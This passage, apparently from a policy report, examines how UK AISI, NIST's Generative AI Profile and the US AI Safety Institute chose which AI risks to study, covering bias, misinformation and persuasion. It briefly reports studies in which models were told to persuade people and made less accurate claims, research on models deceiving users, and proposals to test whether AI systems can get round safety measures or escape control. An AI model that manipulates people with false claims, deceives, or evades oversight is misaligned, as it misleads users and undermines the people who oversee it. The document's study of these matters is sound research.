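- **Patients.** King's College London tested a model that hospitals were trying out to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, who were often young. Women were also underrepresented among the cases in its training data. The team changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians at a workshop then agreed with the improved model about 90 per cent of the time.
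- **Investors.** The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a language model that judges whether financial news is good or bad. It found no significant difference between the global North and South, but adding a large number or a strongly positive sentence could change the model's verdict. (DSIT nevertheless concluded that every project had found some bias.)

The fourth project did test general-purpose models. Coefficient Systems, a small company, worked with Bays Consulting on the use of AI to sift job applications. The researchers had a language model write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, then gave the CVs names that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. They asked nine language models to rank the eight candidates, 200 times for each job. A fair model would rank each group first about equally often.

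One of the models favoured Black candidates and women for a job in human resources, but Asian candidates and men for a job as a senior software engineer. Averaging the results for the two jobs would have hidden part of this, because the preferences for women and for men would have partly cancelled out.

This experiment counts against one version of the staffing explanation, that the institute neglected bias because its researchers didn't know how to test for it. Some research on discrimination, such as a field study of welfare decisions, needs skills that machine-learning engineers lack. But the CV test is an automated evaluation with a few thousand runs. By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse alone, so its engineers could surely have built this one too. They may not have thought it was important, or may have thought it was someone else's job.

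### Assurance and the regulators

The other programme in Kyle's letter was "AI assurance", the methods an organisation uses to check that an AI system works properly and to show this to others. Kyle gave no budget for it. The company that makes or buys the system, or a specialist it hires, usually does the testing, so a government can promote assurance without testing any models itself.

The CV project shows that this was far from a working system of checks. The team reviewed the screening products on sale to employers and found that many were closed to outside scrutiny, which made their decisions hard to explain or challenge. Sophie Carr, who runs Bays Consulting, told DSIT there was "a pressing need for standardised oversight" of algorithms.

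Two regulators supported the Challenge. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, discussed with the winners how a biased system could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, advised on matters such as which university staff should see students' sensitive data. Both said they would continue to work on AI. The Commission planned to challenge uses of AI that conflicted with equality or human rights law, and the Information Commissioner's Office was working on automated decisions. In their accounts of the Challenge, neither regulator mentioned tests of general-purpose models.

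Other officials were working on bias, as Kyle and Mian had told MPs, but mainly through grants, advice and the enforcement of existing law. Nothing Kyle named made anyone responsible for checking each new general-purpose model for discrimination before its release, the way UK AISI checked whether models could help with cyber attacks.

### A new head for societal impacts

The institute had stopped mentioning bias in its accounts of its testing a year before Kyle's letter. The founding paper of November 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under societal impacts. Three months later, Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, wrote that the societal impacts work would measure how much interacting with AI affects people and find out what they use it for at home and at work.

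The same report announced that Rumman Chowdhury, the machine-learning ethics specialist who was to have developed this work, would no longer be a research director. Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work instead. Hogarth said the change was partly so that Chowdhury could continue with other projects, and that the institute would find other ways to collaborate with her.

During those three months, a scientist who studies how people learn and make decisions replaced an expert on discrimination by algorithms, and the plan shifted from how AI treats people to how people respond to AI. Sunak, Donelan and Hogarth held the same posts throughout, so this may be the clearest case in the institute's history of an agenda changing with its staff and not with its ministers.

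The evidence is still ambiguous. Hogarth may have wanted a different programme and chosen Summerfield to run it, in which case the agenda came first. The description was only a sentence long, so it could have left things out. Summerfield also did not come from the safety community, although he had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days. If his arrival moved the institute away from bias, the cause was an experimental scientist's interests rather than the effective altruism that critics usually blame.

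### Chatbots and voters

The team's two largest published studies give a good idea of what Summerfield's programme became. The first, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), examined whether people were using chatbots to learn about politics and whether this left them misinformed. The researchers surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024 and estimated that 32 per cent of chatbot users, or up to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one to look up information relevant to their vote. In a separate question about sources of political news, the figure for chatbots was lower, at 9 per cent.

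The researchers then ran randomised trials. In the first, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or with an ordinary search engine, and then rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

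Research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and chatbots and search worked about equally well. The study's statistical model estimated the benefit of research at 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search at only 0.02. The uncertainty range for that difference, −0.09 to 0.13, was wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so a small difference remains possible. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

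In a second trial, with 1,711 people, researchers tried to make the chatbot do harm. They told GPT-4o either to flatter users by supporting what they already believed or to argue for a view picked at random. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to people's beliefs compared with the standard version.

These results are reassuring but may not last. Most of the chatbots in the study could not search the web, and search engines have since added AI summaries. Luettgau and colleagues also left out models known for strong political bias, and they covered only one election in one country. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that models change with each release and that the pattern could be different in future.

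Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who co-wrote the study, founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a partner of the Taskforce in the institute's first months. Misinformation, one of the harms Sunak had promised the institute would examine, did get a serious study, published in September 2025, seven months after Kyle said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

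The second study was much bigger and its results were less comforting. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person to adopt a particular position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

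Tailoring an AI's arguments to information about each person added less than half a point of persuasion on the 100-point scale, though a common fear was that AI would persuade people this way. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

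The most effective tactic was to offer plenty of facts. Models told to use information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had compared with professionals, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pressed for more facts may run out of reliable ones.

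Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make weak models persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little money could therefore avoid the safeguards on commercial models. With every technique combined, they estimated an average effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, with 30 per cent of the model's claims inaccurate.

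The research continued with stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

Several of the explanations fit this work. Security agencies would like to know whether a hostile government could sway British voters with a cheap model, and the paper mentions political unrest and covert influence campaigns. People worried about loss of control would like to know whether an AI system could talk its way past its overseers. But the design, in which paid volunteers report their beliefs before and after an experience that the researchers control, is standard in experimental psychology. A government could have studied many things under "societal impacts", and Summerfield's team chose ones that suited his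 training.

### Influence, reliance and resilience

Between September 2024 and June 2026, AISI published five posts from the team under the heading "Human Influence". Two are the studies above. The other three cover whether people want AI to behave like a person, how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's flattery, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask them. All five concern how AI affects people's beliefs and relationships, and none is about whether AI treats one group worse than another.

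A separate societal resilience team worked on harms from the spread of AI through the economy. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, from summer 2025, lists four priorities for the team. Two of them, overreliance and market instability, were already in the institute's research agenda. The others were emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young people, and criminals' use of AI for fraud. The team also wanted to monitor the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice, and to find out which groups were most at risk, so its work could have covered discrimination even though that was not one of the four priorities.

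The team said it chose risks that current or near-term models make possible, that could do serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. Discrimination by language models in hiring seems to meet all three conditions, as the Coefficient experiment had just shown. But AISI's wider research agenda might have excluded it, because the agenda also gave preference to risks that the most advanced abilities make much worse, and a cheap, old model can discriminate as much as a new one.

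This condition makes sense because the institute's special advantage was its access to new models. But it also favours the safety community's subjects over those of a consumer regulator, whose staff would more naturally start with the number of people affected. Whoever wrote the criteria had therefore already settled much of the argument about bias.

### Was the definition of safety too narrow?

Critics had objected to the narrow focus before the institute opened. In October 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* reported that many people in industry, universities and civil society thought the Bletchley summit's agenda paid too little attention to harms that AI was already causing.

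Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, criticised the Taskforce's hiring in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. The Taskforce had promised to recruit technical experts "at start-up speed", but Vallor and Luger argued that engineers working alone have a poor record on safety. Car designers relied on crash-test dummies shaped like the average man, unaware of what they had overlooked, and produced cars that were more dangerous for women. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, were also unaware that they had failed to make them accurate for patients with darker skin, and during the Covid pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

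This was a version of the staffing explanation, published while the first staff were still arriving, and events have partly supported it. The institute later hired social scientists, and its research widened to include persuasion, dependence and the economy, but it did not resume work on bias. Recruiting from outside machine learning broadened the agenda only towards the subjects those recruits studied.

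By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had a more fundamental complaint, that existing tests favour some risks over others and are particularly bad at measuring effects on minority communities. Its researchers reached this conclusion in *Safety first?* (2024) after speaking to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals. Testing one version of a model may also be little help in judging the next. And safety depends on where and how people use a system, so no test of the model alone can establish it. For example, nobody could have found the bias identified in the King's College project without hospital records.

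The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted UK AISI to test products in real settings alongside each sector's regulators, with legal powers to see training data and block dangerous releases. Hiring a few more specialists in discrimination would not have satisfied this criticism, because it called for a different sort of organisation. UK AISI had no power to regulate anything, and the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

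Defenders of a narrow definition of AI safety argue that no single body can cover everything. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, compared the broad view to asking America's workplace safety agency to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and should have different names. Drawing on safety science, Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has stretched to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm.

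Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued instead that researchers and company safety teams had always used the broad meaning of "safety" and that the British institute had narrowed it.

The more practical argument for a narrow remit is that a small team should do what nobody else is doing. This was reasonable in 2023, because few governments could test for loss of control and the Fairness Innovation Challenge had just opened. It became less convincing when the Challenge ended in March 2025. DSIT reported on the results that December and called them a foundation for future work, but announced no second round. AISI itself argued that government should study questions that might otherwise go unanswered, and regular bias testing of new general-purpose models had become a fairly good example of such work. The subject was not abandoned altogether,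 because academic programmes on responsible AI continued.

Britain's institute had hardly begun testing for bias, so the work did not move from there to another body. The small amount of work done elsewhere shrank when the Challenge closed. The institute's leaders had dropped bias from their plans by February 2024, although ministers had officially asked for such testing, and Kyle made the omission official a year later. The leaders' decision supports the staffing explanation in a broad sense, but Kyle made his as a minister, not as a member of the institute's staff.

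### The American reversal

The United States began with the wider definition. US AISI's initial mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills, according to Albergotti. Nelson pointed out that the vice president's speech on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit had covered fraud against older people and surveillance of workers.

US AISI's parent agency, NIST, had also worked on bias before the institute existed. In 2019 it tested face recognition software and found that many programs made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others, and in 2022 it published guidance on identifying and managing bias in AI. In 2024 it started Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme for studying what happens when people use AI systems in realistic conditions. ARIA was closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted than anything UK AISI did. It was part of NIST's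 Information Technology Laboratory, so in America the work on social effects was done outside the safety institute, by people who had measured technology professionally since long before 2023.

The change came from the White House. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, NIST removed mentions of AI fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

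NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in a March presentation to its advisory committee. ARIA still existed, at least officially, to help organisations that wanted to evaluate their systems. Its description mentioned the "positive or negative impacts" of AI but not fairness. The laboratory also had a project on deepfakes, as the Action Plan had recommended.

Political bias in Chinese models did get more attention. The Action Plan directed NIST to test these models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and CAISI, as the institute was then called, reported that DeepSeek's models advanced the party's narratives. Testing general-purpose models for political slant is technically not so different from testing them for racial or gender bias. American staff evidently had the skills for such work, and politicians decided which slant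 they should look for. Nothing in NIST's account of CAISI's own work concerned discrimination.

American government testing for bias shrank, and its terms dropped out of official use, because the White House ordered it. The safety community had little to do with this. People in the field told Albergotti in 2024 that some members of the community had wanted to keep the issues of bias and extinction separate, partly for fear that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke". But the administration opposed the language of fairness throughout government, including in a standards agency with few ties to the community, so different recruits at the institute could hardly have prevented the change.

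Britain gave its institute more freedom. If Chowdhury had stayed as a research director and hired a few people with similar backgrounds, the institute would probably have published tests of bias in general-purpose models in 2024, because ministers had asked for them and the methods were simple. It is much less certain that such a team could have survived Kyle's letter.

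## NIST's Generative AI Profile as a comparison

Nobody can observe the agenda that different staff would have written for UK AISI, but in July 2024 another group of officials published its own list of the risks of much the same technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks of AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video, and suggests 212 ways to manage them. The 12 risks include harmful bias and help with building weapons, but not loss of control.

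### How NIST wrote it

The Profile adapts the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST released in January 2023. The Framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Each function has numbered headings, and an organisation decides what to do under each one.

Work on the Profile began before the British or American institute existed. NIST launched a public working group on generative AI on 22 June 2023 (NIST, 2023). Volunteers could sign up until 9 July and choose to help write the Profile. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI made the Profile one of NIST's official tasks, with a deadline of 26 July 2024. NIST published a draft on 29 April, took comments until early June and met the deadline.

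The working group had only four topics: how organisations govern AI, test it before release, and report incidents, and how anyone can trace where content came from. NIST noted that most of the suggested actions deal with these topics. The scope of the consultation therefore determined part of the agenda, whatever the writers thought of each risk.

NIST names eight contributors, some of them employees and others visiting researchers: Elham Tabassi, Reva Schwartz, Patrick Hall, Shomik Jain, Jesse Dunietz, Chloe Autio, Martin Stanley and Kamie Roberts. The Profile includes no biographies, so job titles and staff lists are the main evidence of their backgrounds. In 2023 Schwartz was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias, and Tabassi was an associate director of its Information Technology Laboratory. In 2024 Hall and Jain were on a team that Schwartz led, according to Tabassi's presentation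 *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). The Profile also cites a 2023 paper on algorithms and equal opportunity whose first author is an S. Jain, presumably the same person. Dunietz has since presented NIST's pilot scheme for writing AI standards faster.

None of this evidence connects any of the eight to the safety community, but the lists give little more than a name for Autio, Roberts and Stanley. The evidence shows that a specialist in bias had a leading role, but it doesn't rule out ties to the safety community.

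Rumman Chowdhury was also an associate of Schwartz's team in June 2024. The British institute had replaced her as research director by February of that year. She is not among the Profile's named contributors, but her move illustrates a problem for any comparison of this kind. People tend to go where their subject is welcome, so an agency's staff and agenda can come to match without either having caused the other.

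### The 12 risks

Sorted into the three families, with a fourth row for what fits none of them, the list looks like this:

| Family | Risks in the Profile |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; information security (AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves); obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Social harms | Harmful bias and homogenisation; data privacy; information integrity (misinformation and disinformation); confabulation (confident falsehoods); dangerous, violent or hateful content; human-AI configuration (over-reliance, emotional entanglement and needless distrust) |
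| Loss of control | None |
| Outside all three | Environmental impacts; intellectual property; value chain (badly vetted data, models and software from suppliers) |

Two of the social harms, disinformation and violent content, could be counted as misuse instead, because they often involve somebody who means to do damage. The first row would then have five risks and the second four, and the third would still be empty.

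NIST grouped the risks in its own way in a footnote, drawing partly on the interim version of the international report that Bengio chaired. That report listed loss of control as one of the ways AI could malfunction. NIST put confabulation, dangerous recommendations, privacy, bias and supplier problems under the corresponding heading, but did not include loss of control, although it evidently knew the interim report had.

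### The evidence rule

NIST limited the Profile to risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written. This excluded, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems."

Such a rule excludes most of the 2024 case for worrying about loss of control, because that case was largely about abilities models did not yet have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) accepted that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that the risks "may seem speculative".

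But NIST did not apply the rule very strictly to weapons. The section on them opens with "In the future". In it, NIST cites research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and acknowledges that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. Meanwhile, the Profile's reference list includes a 2023 technical report finding that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure, and a survey of AI deception. One could defend the distinction by saying that researchers had at least run experiments on weapons, even if the results were mostly reassuring. Still, the evidence for weapons risks and deception differed less than NIST's treatment of them did.

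The executive order does not explain the difference either. It defined a class of powerful models partly by three dangerous abilities: helping people make weapons, enabling cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. NIST quoted the start of that definition in a footnote but stopped before the abilities. So the White House had mentioned the subject, although the order's instruction to write the Profile did not require NIST to cover it.

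The rule is sensible in a guide for ordinary organisations. A hospital that buys a chatbot can check whether it misleads patients, but can do very little about a hypothetical successor that resists being switched off. The same rule would be nearly circular for a testing institute, whose job is to produce the evidence. UK AISI's replication tests produced the kind of data NIST was asking for. NIST also promised to add risks in later revisions as evidence of them appeared, so the rule postponed coverage of loss of control more than it ruled it out.

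### What the safety community asked for

People did raise the subject with NIST. Nine of the 82 entries (11 per cent) in NIST's list of comments on the draft are from safety-community groups: Apollo Research, the Center for AI Policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Conjecture, Control AI, FAR AI, the Future of Life Institute, METR and MIRI. Fewer came from civil rights and privacy groups. It is harder to establish whether members of the safety community also joined the working group, because the Profile names its nine leads but not the other volunteers.

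Several of them wanted to add risks to the list. In *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*, the Center for AI Policy argued that any list of harms is incomplete without takeover, in which AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals. It reasoned that writing a strategic plan is not fundamentally different from writing an essay, so systems that could write essays would soon write strategic plans and then act on them as agents.

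Murray, Schuett and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (2024) on their own behalf. They proposed adding six risks: loss of control, job losses, persuasion and deception, accidents, election interference, and "collective failure", such as many employers hiring with the same model when it is biased against one group. None of the six became a separate risk in the final version. NIST turned down some fairly ordinary suggestions as well as the extreme one, loss of control, so a dislike of the safety community's concerns can't be the whole explanation.

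The draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration. MIRI asked NIST to move misalignment into its own category and expand it. NIST instead dropped it from the human-AI configuration category. The word "misalignment" still appears in an appendix, in a passage about acceptable-use policies.

The commenters had more success with individual actions. MIRI suggested that developers regularly review their guardrails, especially when a system is working in new circumstances, and recheck the reasons for thinking it safe to deploy. The final version includes this almost word for word. NIST also adopted MIRI's sentence about ensuring people can deactivate systems when necessary, but left out the next phrase, "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary".

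Another of MIRI's proposals differs more from its closest match in the Profile. MIRI wanted developers to evaluate a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", while the Profile suggests evaluating a system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". The system itself gets round the safeguards in MIRI's version, but in NIST's it has a weakness that somebody else could exploit. NIST tagged the action as relating to weapons information and information security. If NIST worked from MIRI's sentence, a small edit turned a test for loss of control into a test for misuse.

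A proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had a similar result. Before NIST wrote the draft, IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended response plans for three kinds of dangerous capability: weapons, cyber attacks and model autonomy. The final Profile suggests a test plan and response policy for weapons and cyber attacks. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents* proposed continuous monitoring of autonomous systems and built-in ways for people to take over. Neither measure is among the five actions the Profile lists under the heading that the thread named.

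Murray and colleagues had also asked for staged release of models, better protection for whistleblowers and thresholds for pausing development. The final version mentions staged release, whistleblower protection and a plan to halt dangerous systems. Other commenters may have wanted the same things, so Murray and colleagues' influence is uncertain. NIST's whistleblower action covers people who report a breach of the law or a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to the public, which would probably not help an employee worried about a future model.

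The safety community thus got practical precautions into the document but not the worry behind them. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of drafters mattered, because nine organisations made their case in writing and officials with other priorities decided how much of it to use. It is weaker evidence that the drafters' personal backgrounds mattered, because a cautious standards agency might have edited the same way with almost any authors.

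### Counting the suggested actions

NIST tagged each suggested action with the risks it addresses. The figures below come from a hand count of every action in the Profile's tables. An action with several tags counts once under each, so the shares overlap.

| Tag | Actions out of 212 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 73 | 34% |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation, or civil rights | 57 | 27% |
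| Information security | 51 | 24% |
| Weapons information or capabilities | 31 | 15% |

The second row includes one action that NIST tagged with "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks.

The tags show how widely the writers thought a risk was relevant, which only loosely measures how much they cared about it. Of the 31 weapons actions, 14 are also tagged with bias, mostly because they give general advice such as consulting outside experts and affected groups. The information security tag covers routine administration like keeping an inventory of AI systems, so its count overstates the interest in AI-assisted hacking. Information integrity ranks first largely because tracing the origin of content was one of the working group's four topics.

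Even with these reservations, bias is a major topic in the Profile. Only five of the 57 actions are under the Framework's heading for fairness, and the rest are spread through the document. Some are quite detailed. In one, NIST suggests giving a model prompts with very little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", to see what sort of people it produces, and then comparing its performance across demographic groups with standard fairness measures.

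The Generative AI Profile has no tag for loss of control, so none of its actions could be labeled that way. Its closest material is the actions on halting and deactivating systems and a single mention of "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats.

### A guide and a testing institute

Their different tasks could explain much of the contrast between NIST and UK AISI. NIST wrote for any organisation that uses generative AI, and most of those will deal with bias, privacy leaks and false answers long before they encounter a model that copies itself to another computer. UK AISI had early access to the most advanced models and was told to look for dangers that only a government could test for. If the two bodies had swapped staff but kept their tasks, the Profile would probably still have covered bias, and UK AISI would still have tested for cyber attacks.

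The Profile also inherited its structure from the Framework. Fairness was one of the Framework's headings in January 2023, and the executive order asked for a companion to the Framework, so leaving bias out would have been odd. Politicians supported this emphasis at the time, but a later administration reversed it, and NIST removed fairness language. Since US AISI was in the same agency, the Profile's writers may have thought that extreme risks were US AISI's responsibility. If so, this left a gap, because US AISI's guidance for developers covered only misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* pointed this out and asked for equivalent guidance on misalignment.

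The comparison is more useful on weapons. A group that included a leading bias specialist, and had no known members from the safety community, listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons first and attached 31 actions to them. Officials therefore could take catastrophic misuse seriously without colleagues from the safety community. This counts against treating UK AISI's biological and chemical tests as a sign of capture, and it fits the mandate and security explanations well.

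However, much of the research NIST cited on weapons came from organisations such as RAND and OpenAI, which had some ties to the safety community, so the community's ideas may have reached NIST through published work. Biosecurity specialists also sent in comments, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). But the community had also published work on loss of control, and nine sets of comments and a line in the president's order drew attention to that risk, yet NIST did not take up the community's ideas about it.

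We can't estimate from the Profile how much UK AISI would have worked on loss of control with other staff. It is one document, from another country, with a different purpose, and the share of tags in a guide can't be converted into a share of researchers in a laboratory. But it does make some outcomes more plausible than others. Suppose Schwartz's team had moved to London in late 2023 and received the British founding paper. Because that paper specified tests of deception and replication, the team could not have set the subject aside as speculative. It would probably have run a few such tests, perhaps later than the real institute did, and published results on bias within the first year. It seems much less likely to have set up a fund for alignment theory, since its members wanted evidence of a risk before listing it.

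## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two of the three people who had proposed debate as a way to train AI, joined government institutes in April 2024. Irving started at UK AISI, and Christiano became head of AI safety at US AISI. UK AISI later set up an alignment team and a large alignment fund, while NIST's list of the US centre's work includes nothing comparable. Because the two men had such similar backgrounds, the difference must come mostly from the institutes' money, instructions and politics.

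### Seven leaders from different fields

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, chose the institute's leaders in two rounds. In February 2024, she named Elizabeth Kelly, who had been a special assistant to the president for economic policy, as director, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elham Tabassi, the chief AI adviser at NIST, became chief technology officer. She also worked on the Generative AI Profile.

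Five more people followed in April, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*:

- **Paul Christiano**, head of AI safety, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center.
- **Rob Reich**, senior adviser, was a Stanford political scientist and a former director of the university's ethics centre.
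- **Mark Latonero**, head of international engagement, had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and advised the United Nations human rights office.
- **Adam Russell**, chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies.
- **Mara Campbell**, acting chief operating officer, was a lawyer who had managed operations elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

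Only Christiano clearly came from the safety community. Reich and Latonero knew the arguments about ethics and human rights well, so the institute had people who could object if its agenda became too narrow. But their jobs were to deal with civil society groups and foreign governments, and neither ran a research programme.

The department had already chosen the subject of Christiano's research. He was to design and conduct tests of advanced models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", and to advise on reducing the risks. The job description did not mention alignment research. Irving, by contrast, had been asked what he thought his institute should do and had filled a whiteboard with topics.

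### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, a month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should have priority) would damage the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. VentureBeat also reported that the choice came directly from Raimondo.

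The evidence for this is thin. The story relies on two anonymous sources and does not make clear whether either worked at NIST. It gives no number, so the threat could have come from two people or a whole laboratory. The story cites no letter or email, and no scientist objected by name, though anyone inside a small agency would have good reason to stay anonymous. Some staff probably did object, but two unnamed sources are not enough to establish what VentureBeat called an "internal crisis".

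Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who was quoted by name in the story, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in Biden's executive order on AI, including those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also understood why NIST's scientists might be uneasy. The agency had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he said, and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks". In a separate post, he defended the speed of the hiring as necessary to meet the order's deadlines.

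Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when VentureBeat published. The closest thing to an official response was the April announcement, in which Raimondo described the new leaders as "the best in their fields". Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, welcomed them and said they would help establish "measurement science". Neither statement addressed the reported threats.

In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee also wrote to NIST, criticising its lack of transparency and its failure to announce a competition for planned research grants. VentureBeat reported that their complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with some links to effective altruism. An official who wanted to fund outside alignment research would therefore have had to expect questions about who would receive the money. UK AISI's grant schemes do not seem to have faced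 similar scrutiny.

### What the institute produced

US AISI's strategy, published in May 2024, had broad goals, such as advancing the science of AI safety, which left room for alignment research. But the more specific work that followed was nearly all about misuse.

The institute's main guidance for developers, AI 800-1, covered how to manage the risk that people misuse "dual-use" models, which are powerful general models that can do both useful and dangerous work. NIST released a second draft in January 2025. The guidance did not cover misalignment.

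Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In late 2024, it and UK AISI jointly tested models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Software and AI development matters for loss of control because a model that can improve AI systems needs less help from people. It is also an ordinary commercial skill, so testing for it did not require any particular view of AI risk.

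Security agencies had a formal role by November 2024, when the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as the first members. The National Security Agency (NSA) took part through the Defense Department, and ten national laboratories took part through the Energy Department. The members would contribute expertise and equipment, develop tests together and attack models in joint exercises to find weaknesses.

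The TRAINS taskforce was to work on nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Loss of control was not among the named subjects. Its stated aim was to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, so it had grown under a president who saw little value in the word "safety".

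This is close to what the security explanation predicts. The mandate explanation also fits, because Biden's national security memorandum on AI had called for agencies to work together. The institute may have tested for autonomy in private, but no public document from 2024 shows that loss of control or alignment had its own team, budget or guidance. Social harms received no more support, even with Reich and Latonero in the leadership, so the lack of an alignment programme wasn't simply the result of one faction winning over the other.

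### A narrower mandate

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Donald Trump returned to office. That June, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Lutnick promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

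According to NIST, the centre's new instructions were to focus on "demonstrable risks" of misuse and to lead unclassified tests. The emphasis on proof resembles the evidence rule that NIST staff had adopted for the Generative AI Profile under Biden. The agency's habits and the new administration's politics both favoured this emphasis.

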